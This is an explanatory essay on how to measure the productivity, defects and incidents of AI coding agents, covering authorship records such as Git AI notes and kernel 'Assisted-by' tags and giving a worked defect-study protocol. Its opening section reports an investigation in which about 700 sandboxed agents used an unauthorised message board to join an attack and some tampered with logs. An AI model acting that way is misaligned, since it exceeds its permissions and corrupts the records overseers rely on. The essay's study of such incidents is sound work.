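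The investigators focused on July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The investigators knew how many agents had used the board as well as how many had attacked, so these figures give a participation rate of about 58%. The transcripts also recorded agents' reasoning. A passage quoted under the report's copy on LessWrong shows that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join. If the agents had worked through employees' logins, the account names alone could not have revealed the figure of 700 or the refusal.

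The logs were not fully reliable. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake in some way. If this put 7% of the 1,200 agents in the wrong group, and all the errors went in the same direction, the number of attackers could be as low as 616 or as high as 784. Even 616 is just over half of the agents. Logs are better evidence when the agents they record can't alter them.

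The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. One LessWrong commenter called the terms of access extremely restrictive and said investigators should have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

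The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least to review the companies' own investigations. METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Without a common rule for what companies must log, a company that records its agents' actions carefully would appear to have more incidents than one that does not.

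## What a valid measurement would need

A company should log different things about its agents depending on whether it wants to test a claim about productivity, defects or incidents. The last row of the table gives the labelling error that would reduce the measured result by about a tenth.

The last row of the table gives the labelling error that would remove about a tenth of the measured result.

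| | Productivity | Defects | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A task fixed in advance, or a developer's work over a month | A merged line or commit | One incident, out of a known number of agent actions |
| AI involvement | Any use, and how much | Share of merged lines that an agent wrote | What the agent did, and whether a person approved it |
| Comparison group | Similar developers or tasks with known AI use | Human-written code for similar tasks in the same project and months | People with the same access to the same systems |
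| Error that removes a tenth | AI use rises a tenth as much among controls as among adopters | Wrong AI labels and wrong human labels add up to 10% | Records miss one agent-caused incident in ten |

These limits assume that the mislabelled work resembles the rest. If it doesn't, a smaller error can distort the results more. Explaining a single incident depends on whether the record identifies the agent's action, and an average error rate doesn't help with that.

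"AI involvement" can mean any use of AI, the share of the code that AI wrote, or how independently an agent worked. If an agent wrote 30 of the 100 lines in a commit, the commit is AI work under an "any use" rule, human work under a majority rule, and 30% AI by share of lines. None of these describes autonomy, because an agent could write every line of a commit under a developer's constant direction or without supervision. *Predicate Specification* (2026), a draft format for authorship records, therefore classifies a commit as human, AI-assisted or AI-autonomous, and has further fields for the human share of the code and for a person's approval.

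In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) measured AI's share of the code byte by byte. They work at Google and studied 3.52 million code changes at what they describe only as a large technology company. The company's tools log the origin of code during editing. If AI produced 30 of the 40 bytes in a line, the line is 75% AI, and three quarters of any code checker warning about it counts against AI and the rest against people. The study combines inline completion and agents in one AI category, so its headline comparisons can't show whether autonomy matters.

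### How Git AI records authorship

Most projects have no such logging. Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that creates a provenance record, meaning a record made at the time of writing that links lines to the tool or person that produced them. It supports the main coding agents and works in four steps:

1. Just before an agent edits a file, Git AI saves a checkpoint and marks every change since the last one as human.
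2. Right after the edit, it saves another checkpoint and marks the new changes as AI, along with the agent, the model and the session.
3. When someone commits, it combines the checkpoints into a list of AI-written line ranges and attaches the list to the commit as a Git note. Git stores notes separately, so the commit message doesn't change.
4. When a rebase, squash or amendment replaces a commit, Git AI copies or merges the old notes onto the new one.

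Suppose an agent writes a 20-line function, a developer rewrites three of the lines by hand, and the agent then adds five more. The note would list 22 of the 25 lines as AI-written, and it should still do so after a squash merge that drops every co-author trailer.

Some Git operations lose the marks. Git AI lists gaps for the command that moves files and for two commands that rewrite or replace history. Merges made through a website need a separate check because they don't happen on the developer's computer.

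Copied code is a bigger problem. Git AI treats any change between agent edits as human, so it counts code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot as the developer's own. It also seems possible that Git AI would count a human-written function as the agent's if the agent moved it to another file, because the lines are new there and appear right after an agent's edit.

No rule for attributing hand-edited lines is fully satisfactory. According to its documentation, Git AI marks them as human, although the commit summary in the *git-ai* README also has a "mixed" category. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links code to the conversation that produced it. This tool instead compares the old and new text and keeps the AI label if their similarity score is above 0.75.

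Suppose a developer changes "<" to "<=" in an AI-written line and causes a bug. Git AI's rule correctly attributes the line to the developer. Tracybot would probably still attribute it to the agent, and the byte-by-byte method would assign nearly all of it to AI. But if the line was already faulty and the developer only renamed a variable, Git AI's rule attributes the agent's bug to the developer. To get both cases right, a defect study needs the earlier versions of the line as well as its final label.

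A missing note is also ambiguous. The developer may have written the code by hand, used an unsupported tool or never installed Git AI. tracevault_core, another program that reads Git AI's notes, counts as human any added line that a note doesn't list. A study that did the same for commits without notes would repeat the mistake of signature-based labels. Studies need a third category, "unknown". Tran and colleagues in effect have one, because they calculate AI shares only from code with informative records.

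Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* claims that the tool is accurate because agents report their own lines, so it never has to infer who wrote them. This avoids a detector's errors, but reports can still be missing or misplaced. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Git AI. Albu and colleagues describe it without testing it, and they evaluated Tracybot by showing 24 people screenshots and asking whether they agreed with its labels. In four of five scenarios, more than 83% agreed, which shows that people find the labeling rule reasonable but not that the labels are correct.

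A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could script sessions in which they know who wrote each line, run every common Git operation on the code, and check the notes against the known authorship.

Independent testing matters more now that Git AI is part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported on September 13 that OpenAI had hired the founders to help prove Codex's return on investment. Companies may now compare Codex with its competitors using a tool that OpenAI owns. There is no evidence that the tool's records favour Codex, and outsiders can check because the code is open source.

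### Tags, scanners and signed records

The Linux kernel project relies on contributors to disclose their use of AI. Under the policy in its *AI Coding Assistants*, they should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can certify the right to submit the code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer who promised to write the policy did not commit to enforcing it.

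In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet (2026), who reposted the patch to seek consensus, wrote that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. In that discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. Pinchart (2026) quotes an earlier proposal to record the degree of use, from translating the commit message to writing everything. At least one copy of the Linux kernel documentation now has the shorter form.

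The short tag separates declared AI work from the rest, but researchers can't use it to calculate error rates for each tool. They need those rates because tools differ so much in whether they sign by default. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes a much fuller record, with lines for the tool, model, task, prompts, responses, token counts and the AI's role. The proposal lets developers put these in a Git note to keep commit messages short.

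CHAOSS, an open-source project that develops measures of software communities, has a disclosure library that reads such marks. The count of 5,682 repositories used it to find four kinds of declaration. In one of these repositories, go-git, the library found declarations on 269 of 731 commits, while RedMonk's narrower rules matched only 12. The count also had to exclude "Assisted-by" lines that credited people. Git AI's notes were not downloaded, so the count would have missed any AI work declared only there.

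*Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft internet standard, points out that a "Signed-off-by" line is whatever the committer types, whereas Git's cryptographic signing binds a commit to a key. agentdiff signs line-level records of which agent wrote what. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record itself may be false. For example, a developer could use AI and sign a statement that none was involved.

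Shared formats would make these records easier to combine. Cursor's *Agent Trace* specifies a format for recording AI contributions by file and line, which any vendor's tool can read or write.

### A study protocol

Better records will help future studies, but most researchers will have to work with incomplete ones for some time. They could handle the errors as follows:

1. Before looking at the outcomes, write down the claim, the unit and the definition of AI work.
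2. Collect a validation sample of commits with known authorship, taken from session logs in the same projects and months as the main data.
3. Check the study's labels against this sample, and report recall and precision for each tool and period.
4. Report the outcome separately for declared AI work, undeclared AI work, mixed work and human work.
5. Hide the labels from whoever decides which commits have defects.
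6. Publish a sensitivity table that shows how large an error would overturn the finding.

The validation sample is the hardest part. *SWE-chat* links almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 repositories to commits, with authorship recorded line by line. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported to public repositories with the tool SpecStory. *SWE-chat* averages only about 25 sessions per repository, too few to estimate error rates for most individual projects.

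People who publish their agent sessions are unlikely to hide their use of AI. If they sign their commits more often than other developers, a validation sample drawn from them will make signature-based labels look more complete than they are. A better sample would come from developers chosen at random, who could keep their logs private by letting researchers run a script that returns only the labels.

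Session logs are better at proving AI use than at ruling it out, because a developer can consult a chatbot that the logs don't cover. To show that a developer worked without AI, researchers need logs from every AI tool the developer uses, or screen recordings like those in METR's first trial.

The sample has to be fairly large. To estimate one tool's recall to within five percentage points, researchers may need about 385 commits known to be that tool's work. Doing this for five tools in each of four quarters would require about 7,700 commits, and more if each developer contributed many similar ones.

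Horikawa and colleagues recommend that studies using a detector instead of signatures report its precision at the real share of AI commits and test it on unfamiliar agents and later months. They also recommend comparing agent commits with human-labelled commits from the same period, and taking the "human" label to mean only that no evidence of an agent was recognised.

### The protocol applied to a defect study

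Suppose a hypothetical study covers 10,000 commits merged in 2026, of which 2,000 carry an AI signature and 8,000 don't. Within six months, developers find defects in 12% of the signed commits and 9% of the unsigned ones, so the measured gap is 3 percentage points.

The researchers define AI work as commits in which AI wrote at least 80% of the merged lines, and human work as commits in which it wrote none. They classify everything in between as mixed. The developers have kept complete logs, and the researchers check a random fifth of each group.

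| Signature | Authorship by the logs | Commits checked | With defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AI | 360 | 43 (11.9%) |
| Yes | Mixed | 40 | 5 (12.5%) |
| No | AI | 320 | 42 (13.1%) |
| No | Mixed | 160 | 18 (11.3%) |
| No | Human | 1,120 | 84 (7.5%) |

The defect rate is 12.5% (85 of 680) for AI commits and 7.5% for human commits. This gap of 5 percentage points, with a sampling range of roughly 2 to 8, is larger than the signatures had indicated. The gap is almost the same, at 4.8 points, if any AI use counts as AI work.

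The signatures have a precision of 90%, and the other 10% of signed commits are mixed. Their overall recall is 53%, but recall differs widely between tools. Suppose tool A wrote 360 of the AI commits and signed 300 of them (83%), while tool B wrote 320 and signed 60 (19%). Most of the signed commits would then come from tool A. If tool B had begun signing by default in July, a study would also need to report its recall separately for each half of the year.

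Without the logs, the researchers could still have published a sensitivity table showing how low the defect rate of hidden AI commits would have to be for the measured gap to disappear. Below that rate, AI commits would have fewer defects than human ones. The table would count all signed and mixed commits as AI work.

| Share of unsigned commits that contain AI work | Defect rate at which the gap disappears |
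|---|---|
| 5% | None; AI commits still have more defects |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 6.6% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 8.1% |

In the 20% row, for example, 1,600 of the unsigned commits contain AI work. If 6.6% of those had defects, AI and human commits would each have a defect rate of 9.6%.

According to the logs, 480 of the 1,600 unsigned commits checked, or 30%, contained AI work. In that row of the sensitivity table, the finding would reverse only if fewer than 7.6% of these AI commits had defects. Their measured defect rate is 12.5%, with a range of about 9.5% to 15.5%, so missing signatures can't explain away the higher defect rate. Without the logs, a reader would have to judge whether hidden AI commits could plausibly have less than two thirds of the signed commits' defect rate.

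Correct labels still wouldn't prove that AI caused the extra defects. The AI commits might be longer or involve harder tasks, so the study should also compare commits of similar size and purpose.

Precise labels alone do not make a comparison fair. Tran and colleagues' labels are far more precise than signatures, but the median AI-generated C++ change had 89 changed lines and the median human one had 33. Which code is "better" also depends partly on the outcome a study chooses. AI changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human changes, but developers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. These two ratios are not adjusted for size, and longer changes have more chances to break a build. Per line of code, warnings about efficiency were 23% more common in AI code, while warnings about correctness and safety were 6% less common.

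### Objections to keeping records

Some developers object to naming the model in a commit. Brauner's patch describes this as "free advertising to proprietary software companies" that adds little useful information. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, agrees that a general mention of AI is enough but cites another developer's reply that tool names can show over time which tools cause more problems. A project can satisfy both sides by putting a neutral tag in the commit message and the tool's name in a Git note.

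Others think the person who submits the code should carry the responsibility alone. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) compares a commit to a signature on a contract and documentation to film credits. It therefore puts AI credits in documentation and bans them from commit messages. The concern about responsibility is sound, but a commit can record both the responsible person and the tool. The kernel's policy reserves "Signed-off-by" for the person and uses "Assisted-by" for the tool.

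Session logs raise a privacy problem because they can contain passwords, personal data and a developer's failed attempts. Git AI has kept transcripts outside Git since version 1.0, and according to its *Changelog*, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. Most defect studies require the line ranges, the tool and the date, but not the conversation.

That reply doesn't cover surveillance at work. Some participants in Albu and colleagues' survey warned that companies could misuse traceability to monitor developers, and the same changelog advertises dashboards that show team leads their teams' usage patterns. A company could keep individual results from managers and give researchers only totals, but its developers would have to trust it to do so.

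The worry that disclosure invites prejudice also has some basis. PeskyPotato looks for AI tags partly to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI, and wants developers to keep adding them for that reason. Good code can lose users and contributors this way. Albu and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which practitioners changed how they reviewed code once it had an AI label.

If reviewers look harder at labelled code, they may find more faults in it before the merge, and it will then seem to have fewer defects afterwards. Hiding the label would avoid this but would deprive reviewers of information they may need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing provenance where review happens, while stressing that a label describes the code's origin and not its quality. Researchers could measure how much the label changes the result by randomly choosing which reviews show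 it.

### When little purely human code is left

Some developers and researchers doubt that the division between AI and human code will stay useful. Participants in the Tracybot survey found it too simple for code that a model wrote and a person later changed, and asked for a record with several layers. People are also writing a smaller share of new code. In Tran and colleagues' data, the AI share of new code in major languages rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of C++ changes that people mostly wrote fell from 72% to 40%.

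The changes people still make themselves may be unusually hard. Suppose people make 50 easy changes with a defect rate of 4% and 50 hard ones with a rate of 12%, for an average of 8%. If agents take over all the easy changes, the human rate rises to 12%, even though nobody has become worse at programming. A study that compared people with agents without accounting for difficulty would make agents look better as they took over more of the easy changes.

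An alternative is to compare different ways of using AI:

- **Models:** which one produces fewer defects on the same tasks.
- **Autonomy:** whether code is better when a developer approves the plan, approves each edit or sees only the finished change.
- **Review:** how many faults reach users after review by one person, two people or another AI system.

These comparisons are suited to a time when most developers use AI, because developers who refuse to work without it might still accept a random choice between two models. Undeclared AI work is also less of a problem, because a comparison between signed commits from two models has no human group in which that work could be miscounted. It can still bias the result if developers sign their good work more often with one model than with the other. Researchers would also need the model's name and some measure of autonomy, which the kernel's short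 tag doesn't provide.

A company can use such studies to decide which agent to use and how closely to supervise it. But without a human baseline, the studies can't show whether an open-source project should ban AI, how much faster developers work with AI, or whether AI has made software less secure overall.

Code written before AI assistants existed can supply part of that baseline because its authorship is not in doubt, but it can't show how today's developers would perform on today's tasks. To measure that, researchers would need trials in which some developers work without AI, with logs to confirm this.
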